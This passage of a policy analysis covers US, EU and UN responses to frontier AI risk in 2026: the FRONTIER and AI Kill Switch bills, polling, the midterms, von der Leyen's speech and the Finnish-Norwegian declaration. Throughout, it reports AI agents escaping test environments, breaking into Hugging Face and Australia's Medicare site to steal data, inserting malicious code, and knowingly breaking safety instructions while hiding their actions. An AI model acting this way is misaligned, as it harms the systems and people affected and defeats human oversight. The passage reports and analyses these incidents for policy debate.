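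Critics have questioned Trump's motives in turn. The New Republic points out that his 2026 financial disclosures list purchases of millions of dollars of shares in companies with AI projects, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. This is a conflict of interest, and voters are entitled to know about it, but it has no more bearing on whether AI is dangerous than Amodei's shares in Anthropic do.

### Defenders and critics in Congress

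Vance and Johnson both backed the president after the posts. Sacks argued that the leading companies can slow down by themselves and that lawsuits already give them a reason to be careful. His defence is more useful to the administration because people can accept it without believing that the danger is imaginary.

The critics object on different grounds. Truthout complains that Trump talked about science-fiction robots and ignored how people already use AI in warfare and to invade privacy. Someone could share that complaint and still think the extinction warnings are exaggerated.

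On 16 September, Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, and Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, led ten members in writing to the leaders of the House. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked for urgent legislation to prevent worse ones, especially attacks on critical infrastructure and the financial system. Three of the ten were Republicans: Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. The announcement, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), doesn't mention Trump, although it came two days after the posts. The omission probably made it easier for the Republicans to sign, because they could ask for a law against AI break-ins without saying that Trump was wrong to dismiss warnings about the end of the world.

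Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is due to become speaker in January 2027, so he will have a large say in whether any of this reaches a vote. In October he declined to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Jeffries and Johnson both support adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill, which suggests that Congress can act more easily against China's AI than on the safety of American AI.

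Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is one of its three chairs.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the main federal bill on frontier AI on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI.

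The bill covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These companies would have to publish information about the models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The obligations vary with the developer's size.

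The outside review is the bill's most unusual part. The government would license competing private organisations to check whether a company has adequately reduced the risk of catastrophe. It would not prescribe how they test, but it could revoke an organisation's licence if the organisation's work proved unreliable in practice. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that the model can keep up with the science better than fixed rules can.

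If firms compete for the work of checking companies, a company might choose the most lenient firm. The threat of losing a licence reduces that danger only if officials find out about bad work in time. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The fiercest argument has been over state laws. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, a much broader 269-page bill from June, would also have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said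 that draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Republicans who favour a single standard think that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so Democrats are not the only ones who dislike the idea.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a stricter version. It would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, and the Commerce Department would have a new Office of AI Security. The bill would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the main concern of the company employees who signed the July letter.

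By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. She may go ahead without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wrote a rival bill with Moran, the AI Kill Switch Act, which could pass sooner because it is narrower. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

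Lieu and Moran introduced the AI kill switch bill in response to the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems offered to customers and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in, the first serious incident, began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for research done before a model goes on sale. Legislators in both places seem to have had dangerous products in mind when they wrote the rules.

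### What Americans told pollsters

In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". The poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

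*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, and as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half considered competing with China that important. The result on human control is less impressive than it looks, since few people would tell a pollster that human control doesn't matter, and they give up nothing by agreeing. The China result is more informative. Competition with China is Trump's main argument for developing AI quickly, and it doesn't seem to persuade most of the public, although Republicans gave it more weight than Democrats did.

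The poll also found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Some of that disapproval must reflect general unhappiness with him or with the country, because 73% in the same survey said things were heading in the wrong direction (AP-NORC, 2026). People did not trust the opposition much more, and few thought either party had an advantage on AI.

Before the summer's incidents, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

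The October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked about particular dangers. Seventy-three per cent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Thirty-three per cent saw a high risk of extinction. Among Democrats the share was 40%, and among Republicans it was 24%, even though Trump had been calling the danger a hoax for weeks. The poll did not define "high", and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might reasonably call that high.

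### Whether AI decided the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. AI was an issue in the campaign, mostly because of data centres.

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. According to other accounts of the poll, the question was about "AI and data centers" together. Neither wording distinguishes voters who fear extinction from those who are angry about electricity bills. Voters could also name several major factors, so the combined 56% doesn't mean that AI decided over half of all votes.

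The local results are clearer. Forty-one measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Some counts were unfinished, and other trackers give different totals. Democrats who had campaigned partly for a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had stopped new permits for data centres before the election.

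CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the elections were clearly a referendum on Trump, and that voters had turned against his party over the cost of living, tariffs and the war with Iran. An investment analyst told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but the CBS explanation is more convincing for the country as a whole. A pre-election survey found strong opposition to data centres in Wisconsin, but voters there ranked the subject below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Anger about data centres probably cost Republicans votes in states such as Texas and Ohio, where Democrats campaigned hard on it. There is little sign that many people changed their vote because of what Trump said about extinction.

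The result still gives Democrats less reason to accept the compromise on state laws that Trahan made with Obernolte in July. But Trump can veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need the votes of about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

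## The European Union's answer: slowing frontier AI and building its own

Constantin reported that the European Commission called for global rules on AI in the week before 11 September 2026. The call came a few days before Trump's "hoax" posts. After Kratsios' speech in New Delhi in February, the Commission must have known that the US government did not want such rules.

Ursula von der Leyen explained the Commission's position in more detail on 16 September, in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. EPRS (2026), the Parliament's research service, describes the yearly address as a way for the Commission to account for its work and announce its priorities. The EU treaties do not require the address, and it changes no law, so its importance depends on what the Commission does afterwards.

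### The argument in von der Leyen's speech

Von der Leyen told the Parliament that models now in development would "allow hacking on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them, Help Net Security reported. The summer's break-ins support her claim about hacking. But if adversaries will soon have such models anyway, European hospitals and power companies need better defences more urgently than a slowdown at Anthropic. A slowdown would help them only if hostile governments were behind and stayed behind until the hospitals and companies had repaired their software.

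She also warned about self-improving models, citing as early signs AI agents that had escaped from their test environments or inserted malicious code. Those cases are good evidence that companies do not fully control their agents, but none of the agents was building a better model. The worry about self-improvement is based mainly on the companies' own accounts of their research.

She then turned to what politicians should do. The chief executives of the most advanced companies, she said, were telling the EU that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her conclusion: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

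This has some merit, because the developers see new models months before anyone else does. But they were less clear than she suggested. Amodei wanted a slowdown, while the July letter called only for the tools that would make one possible. Her summary is much more accurate for Amodei's essay than for the industry as a whole.

An engineer who watched an agent break out of a test can reliably report that it happened, but has no special knowledge of whether China would keep an agreement or how much a slowdown would reduce economic growth. So developers' warnings are a strong reason for politicians to investigate and a weaker reason to adopt the remedy that came with them. The Commission was well placed to investigate because its power under the AI Act to demand information from model providers had taken effect six weeks before the speech.

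Von der Leyen added that Europe could never release AI's potential unless it dealt with the risks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI*, a report by the German news agency dpa. Vance had argued nearly the reverse in Paris, saying that too much caution would prevent the AI revolution. Both claims are about what makes people adopt a technology, and either could be right for different products. A hospital may well refuse to buy software it does not trust, but a teenager probably won't check a chatbot's safety tests before using it.

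### What the Commission promised and what followed

Her main promise on safety was to invite the leading frontier laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also promised joint work on testing with Canada, Britain and other partners. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, attended as her guest, and she proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that would also cover AI and cybersecurity.

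Most of the AI passage was about using the technology in European industry. She promised new initiatives for November, more computing power, and new ways of combining public and private money.

| Promise of 16 September | Situation in early December |
|---|---|
| A meeting with the main frontier laboratories | She gave no date, and there has been no public report of the meeting |
| Work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security | EU and Canadian leaders held a summit in Montreal in the autumn; its results for AI testing are unclear |
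| Initiatives for AI in industry | A special envoy delivered a plan on 30 November |
| New ways of combining public and private money | The Commission proposed an investment fund in late November |
| More computing power | The Commission plans seven very large computing sites, but a budget dispute is holding them up |

The Commission has acted faster on its industrial promises than on its promise about safety. Jim Hagemann Snabe, its special envoy for industrial AI, had been due to report in March 2027, but the Commission brought the work forward because AI was advancing so quickly, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are un nou plan de acțiune pentru a alimenta economia europeană*. Von der Leyen wanted to meet the AI laboratories for the same reason, but eleven weeks after she announced that meeting, it still had no public date.

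The Commission did act on safety during those weeks, using the AI Act to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. The companies must answer, so the questions may achieve more than a discussion would. They also make the promised meeting awkward, because the Commission would be offering help to two companies that it is investigating. Bank supervisors manage to both help and investigate banks, so it is possible. The Commission could help by telling the companies whether an agreement to slow down together would break EU competition law, which it enforces.

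### Her critics in Europe

Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". The employees' July letter had used the phrase before Amodei did, and its origin does not make the idea wrong. Crider's complaint is stronger as a criticism of von der Leyen's offer, because promising to support "industry efforts" left companies to decide how much to slow down, and when.

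Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had loosened its digital laws. His criticism applies to the rules for hiring and lending, which the Omnibus delayed, but not to those for frontier models.

Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, was more favourable. He called von der Leyen "unusually direct" about the risks, but he also wanted "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible account of what Europe will do if nobody can show that a system remains under human control. This seems the most useful of the criticisms, because the Commission could act on it without new powers. The AI Act already allows it to take a model off the EU market. If it announced in advance which test results would lead it to do so, companies would know what to avoid, and neither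 they nor the Commission's own inspectors would have to guess how far it would go.

Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, said that expertise at the frontier builds on itself, so people who work on advanced models also become better at evaluating them. This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants Europe to judge these systems. In her view, Europe does not have to win the race to build the largest models, but it needs enough technical depth to keep its advantages in applying AI. Her point helps explain why the leaders who met in Dublin two months later spent so much time discussing money.

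### The Dublin summit

The leaders of the 27 EU countries held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, wrote in his invitation that the "rapid pace of AI development" made the discussion necessary, according to The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*. The meeting was informal, and nobody expected major decisions.

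The leaders heard very different messages from two guests. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reported that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, joined the discussion of competitiveness and Geoffrey Hinton joined the one on AI's effects on society. Mensch told them that Europe had all the technology and talent it needed to lead the AI race but lacked speed, money and coordination, according to people close to him quoted in Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). He would benefit directly from the spending he recommended. Hinton spoke about safety, but the leaders' public statements afterwards were much closer to Mensch's message.

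The leaders' discussion of risk covered fundamental rights, children, elections, the market power of large companies and cybersecurity. InfoCom does not list loss of control among these subjects, though Hinton presumably raised it, since it is the danger he is best known for warning about. The leaders also discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems. Costa thought the EU's experience with the AI Act would help it shape international standards, and he named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, which all include the United States, as places to pursue them.

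Von der Leyen made headlines by estimating that Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment for "technological sovereignty", the ability to use and develop important technologies without another country's permission. The sum includes chip factories, computing capacity and advanced AI models, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). It would come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget, according to cash.ch's *Von der Leyen*. One cannot say how ambitious €500 billion is without knowing the period over which Europe would spend it.

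Von der Leyen expected to raise much less, about €30 billion or 6% of the total, for seven "AI gigafactories", sites large enough for companies to train advanced models. The leaders agreed that Europe should spend heavily, but governments are still fighting over how much of the 2028–2034 budget should go to competitiveness, so even these sites have not properly started.

Estonia and Finland, which also praised AI's benefits, made the most practical safety proposal: a common EU mechanism for responding to serious AI incidents. The AI Act requires companies to report such incidents, but a report does not help a power company while an AI agent is attacking it. The EU already coordinates its response to ordinary cyberattacks, but the company running an AI agent may be the only one able to stop it quickly. That company may be in California and, as happened this summer, may not have noticed the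 attack.

The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium, and a social summit later that year will focus on AI's effects on society, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

### What national leaders said about Trump

News coverage presented von der Leyen's speech as an answer to Trump. The dpa report in Rhein-Zeitung opens by saying she was setting herself against him, and it contrasts her words with his claim of a "sick conspiracy" against AI. She contradicted what he had said two days earlier, but none of the reports in Rhein-Zeitung, Help Net Security or Eunews quotes her naming him.

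National leaders were even more cautious. The French, German and Estonian leaders did not directly criticize Trump's position in their reported remarks at that autumn's two main European meetings on AI, in Dublin and Paris.

Emmanuel Macron of France talked mostly about the AI race. After Dublin, he wrote that Europe had no time to lose and should give its technology companies "their first big contracts". On 2 December he and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, hosted a meeting of technology companies at the Élysée Palace. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* reports that he said there that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that they could win. His view on speed is closer to Trump's than to that of von der Leyen, who called for slowing down. But his remarks don't show that he thinks the warnings are a hoax. He had called for international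 governance of AI at the Paris summit in 2025, and he did not withdraw that call this autumn.

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, signed the pledge from the Élysée meeting, along with the leaders of France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Croatia and the heads of eight large companies. The pledge is about closing Europe's gap with the United States and China. Germany is the clearest case of silence among the three, since Merz's signature is evidence of what he wants for German industry but not of his views on extinction or Trump's posts.

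Estonian prime minister Kristen Michal told AFP before the Dublin summit that people should invest in new technologies and not shrink from them. This resembles Macron's position, but Michal also joined Finland in asking for the incident mechanism. Trump had dismissed the dangers as "things that won't happen". Michal did not mention him but disagreed in substance, since a government that wants a plan for serious AI incidents must expect some to happen. Trump had also held up Google's investment in Finland as an example of what AI brings. Finland welcomed the technology and leads the EU in its use, with 66% of companies using AI in 2025 against an average of 37%, but it still asked for protection when AI goes wrong.

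News reports quote only a few sentences from each leader, and some leaders may have criticised Trump in private or in interviews that got less coverage. They also had good reasons to avoid a quarrel. Ukraine had become the second main subject in Dublin, and Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had flown there the day before to meet the Ukrainian president. A leader who wanted a European seat at the peace talks had nothing to gain by mocking Trump about AI that week. Von der Leyen had similar reasons for tact, but she does not answer to a national electorate, and she spoke two months earlier, soon after the posts appeared.

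### Whether Europe can slow AI down and catch up

Von der Leyen has changed her mind more than once about whether Europe needs its own frontier models. In her 2025 address she said "A European AI is essential for our future independence", Science|Business reported in *Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*. By September 2026 she no longer thought Europe had to develop the frontier itself, and that month she wanted the companies building frontier models to slow down. On 30 November, when she presented Snabe's plan, she said Europe might be behind in building such models and added "we need to speed up here", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

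The best defence of her position is that a country far behind the frontier can catch up without advancing it. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*, so for now a larger Mistral would hardly affect how fast the most dangerous capabilities arrive. Much of what the Commission wants to pay for is also far from the frontier, such as software that helps radiologists find tumours but does not develop more advanced versions of itself.

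Dependence on foreign AI is a safety problem as well as an economic one. In June 2026 Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, which alarmed European governments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). Von der Leyen concluded that if Europe relied on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others". A government that relies on American models may hesitate to take a dangerous one off its market, because its hospitals and banks would have nothing comparable to use. On this view, Europe needs some AI capacity of its own before others will take its rules seriously.

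The first objection to von der Leyen's approach is that a site that can train a model for hospitals can also train a frontier model. She has presented the gigafactories as places where companies can train advanced models within Europe. If the programme succeeds, the world will have another serious competitor at the frontier, backed by governments that have spent heavily and want results. That would make any agreement to slow down harder to reach. Nobody will slow down if every country that is behind promises to accept limits only once it has caught up.

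American and Chinese officials also have an obvious reason to distrust the request, since Europe trails both countries in AI and would gain if they slowed down. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, said in Dublin that she hated "the mantra that Europe has somehow lost the AI race", according to Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on AI, Ukraine*. When senior Europeans talk this way, Trump's officials can easily describe the safety argument as a competitor's tactic, whether or not von der Leyen is sincere.

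For now, this is more a problem of credibility than of danger, because Europe is unlikely to catch up soon. Snabe's plan aims to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. Margarida Silva, a researcher at the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, told Soares and Jahangir that a proposed EU law on cloud computing and AI seeks to triple capacity within the EU. Europe starts from 5% of the world total, so tripling its capacity would raise its share to about 14% if nobody else built anything, or about 7% if everyone else doubled theirs.

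Europe can reconcile the two aims if it accepts for its own companies any limits it asks of American ones. The AI Act goes some way towards this, since its duties apply equally to Mistral and OpenAI, but a slowdown would go further than the Act. The Commission could make its request more believable by attaching conditions to the gigafactories, such as refusing computing time for AI systems that do most of the work of building their successors. In a video message on 3 December, reported in Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026), von der Leyen again called for clear rules and for keeping control in human hands. She has not yet explained whether those rules would ever require a European company to wait.

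## The United Nations: the scientific panel and the declaration of 22 states

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies with a single resolution on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together every year to discuss policy. The resolution passed by consensus, according to the UN's account of the meeting, so the United States did not block it, though that same morning it requested a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

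### What the two bodies can do

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed them. He said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The panel's main task is to write a yearly report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel has no authority to inspect laboratories, demand documents or make rules.

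The Dialogue has no more power than the panel. It exists for discussion and consensus-building, and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the preparations for the first Dialogue, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

Many of the countries that wanted these bodies worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. In 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and asked for help building its members' capacity and for a real part in decisions. So a government's support for the panel is weak evidence that it shares the researchers' fears.

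Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so a politician who cites both reviews is not citing two fully independent sources. The panel covers more subjects than the report, including farming, culture and child safety.

### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. According to the UN's summary, the Assembly voted on the panel only because the American delegate requested it, and at the same meeting it filled two posts on another UN body without a vote.

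America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reported. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and other countries including Norway, Canada and Australia, asked the members to protect the panel's scientific independence. Britain urged them to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. The Ukrainian delegate said this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped run a large state-owned bank.

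The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

This is wrong as a description of the panel, because a committee that summarises research can't regulate anything. It makes more sense as a worry about what might come next. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. Something similar may be starting with AI, since a group of governments asked UN members to consider an international institution for it seven months after the vote. A government that opposes such an institution has some reason to object early.

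This doesn't explain why the United States accepted the same two bodies in August 2025. The delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which may mean she disliked some of its members, but the UN's summary of her remarks includes no names. The administration's general attitude to international bodies had also hardened by February. Eight days after the vote, at the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios rejected all global governance of AI.

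### What the panel has published

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. Governments were to discuss the preliminary findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Shorouk News' *فريق الأمم المتحدة العلمي المستقل يطلق أول تقييم عالمي لفرص الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they had not. It also found that no reliable methods yet existed for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* also reports a finding that bears on who could address these problems. American sites hold 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and Chinese sites about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth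 for everyone else.

The panel's members also said that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is true of some dangers, but a politician could use the same reasoning to justify a precaution against almost anything. It works best for measures that would do little harm if the fear turned out to be mistaken, such as a duty to report serious incidents, rather than a long halt to AI development.

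OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later in July, and the panel devoted its first short brief to the incident. It published an unedited version on 21 September so that leaders arriving in New York for the General Assembly could read it. Bengio named three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. He said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

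That phrase is a little generous to the argument, since the break-in began during an internal test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws more careful conclusions. The immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern is that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

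Trump's officials could accept the lesson about cybersecurity without changing any policy. They would find it harder to accept the panel's suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", because their delegate told the UN to concentrate on tasks that include peace and security.

### Volker Türk's letter

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, published an open letter on AI on 14 September, the same day as Trump's "hoax" posts. He wrote that self-regulation by the companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

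Unlike most of the researchers' warnings, Türk's letter begins with harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance. He then argues that if AI agents acting with little supervision fail, essential services could stop and whole populations could lose their water, heating or access to money. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* quotes his conclusion that "all human rights are at risk". He uses "existential" for all of this, while researchers usually reserve the word for extinction or something equally permanent. His looser use makes the letter less precise, but it also means that Trump's reply to the talk of extinction doesn't answer it, because the failures Türk describes could happen even if humanity were certain to survive.

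He asked companies to monitor their models' behaviour automatically and to tell one another about incidents and effective safeguards. He asked the countries where the largest companies are based, chiefly the United States and China, to make sure those companies act responsibly. He also asked these countries to bring their rules closer together, so that competition doesn't push each of them to weaken its own, according to Reporter.gr's *ΟΗΕ*.

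Türk can't compel anyone to do these things, and he has little influence in Washington. The United States left the UN Human Rights Council in 2025. The Insider's *Верховный комиссар ООН по правам человека предупредил об экзистенциальном риске от ИИ* reports that the United States and Russia objected to his second term in July 2026.

### The call led by Finland and Norway

Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, launched their declaration on 21 September. The one-page text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that people must develop and use it in line with international law. They cite the summer's break-ins and the warnings of "leading scientists and executives", then make three requests.

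| Addressed to | Request | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access | Who would make the testing mandatory |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise for countries in every region | Which incidents count as serious, and who receives the reports |
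| UN member states | To "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds | The thresholds, the institution's powers and its place in the UN |

The declaration's requests are not binding. The signatories "call for" action but don't promise to pass a law or give money by any date, even though they address the second and third requests to governments like their own. The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, which cannot make a test compulsory for their competitors. The text goes further than the Bletchley Declaration in one respect, by raising the possibility of an institution that could check what companies and governments are doing.

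The signatories did not ask for a slowdown. Ursula von der Leyen signed the declaration five days after backing a slowdown in Strasbourg. Leaving out that request probably made it easier to collect signatures, especially from governments that want more AI investment.

News reports often spoke of 22 countries, but there were 22 signatures from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The countries were:

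- in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- elsewhere in Europe: Iceland, Moldova and Norway
- outside Europe or partly outside it: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

The signatories included a good part of Europe and several middle-sized powers, but only eight of the 27 EU members signed at the launch. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* noted that France, Italy and Poland were missing. The United States and China, which together hold about nine-tenths of the largest computers, did not sign. Neither did Britain, which was reluctant to annoy the White House.

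The organisers had doubts about the UN. Stubb told Politico he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, "within the UN framework". But he wanted to leave the UN's role open, in case some governments rejected the idea only because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the idea, because he thought those groups were more focused.

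Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, thought the effort was a distraction. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said governments could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. He is right that this would be faster than negotiating an agreement, but hacking laws generally require intent, so they fit the July break-in poorly. Governments can also enforce existing law while they negotiate, as the EU is doing.

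The call has produced little so far. On 12 November Norway and Britain signed a statement of intent promising to look for ways their two initiatives could support each other. They also want closer contact on testing between UK AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Trump's speech and the argument for sovereignty

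Trump addressed the General Assembly the day after the Finnish-Norwegian launch. In *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Hughes quotes him as saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, and promised that the Justice Department would watch it closely. He repeated that the fears were a hoax, but he also said that "every major new technology brings challenges" and that AI was no exception, according to The Journal (2026).

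Nobody had proposed such a scheme, since the signatories had asked governments only to explore an institution. But he was rejecting the kind of institution that could set standards and verify compliance, and he had little reason to wait until somebody had designed one.

There is a good argument for sovereignty, though he did not make it at any length. AI rules involve trade-offs between safety, growth, privacy and defence, and people who dislike the choices made can vote out their government but not a UN agency. In the General Assembly, countries with no frontier AI companies could outvote the one that has most of them and would bear most of the burden. Inspectors would also need access to some of the world's most valuable secrets, and Ukraine's complaint about the Russian expert shows that governments already distrust one another's nominees on a panel that only writes reports. Finally, when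 one country adopts a bad rule, others can see the damage and avoid the same mistake, which they could not do if the rule applied everywhere at once.

Like Kratsios' objections in New Delhi, most of these points are arguments only against a powerful world regulator. Countries could share reports of incidents without American voters losing any control over American law. The first point, that people should be governed only by those they can vote out, also implies that Australians have a grievance when an American company's software breaks into an Australian government system.

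### The Medicare breach

According to a Politico article that mitk.am carries in Armenian, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told the General Assembly that OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and stolen health data. Australia signed the Finnish-Norwegian call that week.

In the same article, Gina Neff, who directs a centre for technology and democracy at Cambridge, described this as a cybercrime against a state and objected to calling it a case of a rogue agent. She said other countries would have to defend themselves if Washington did not restrain its companies.

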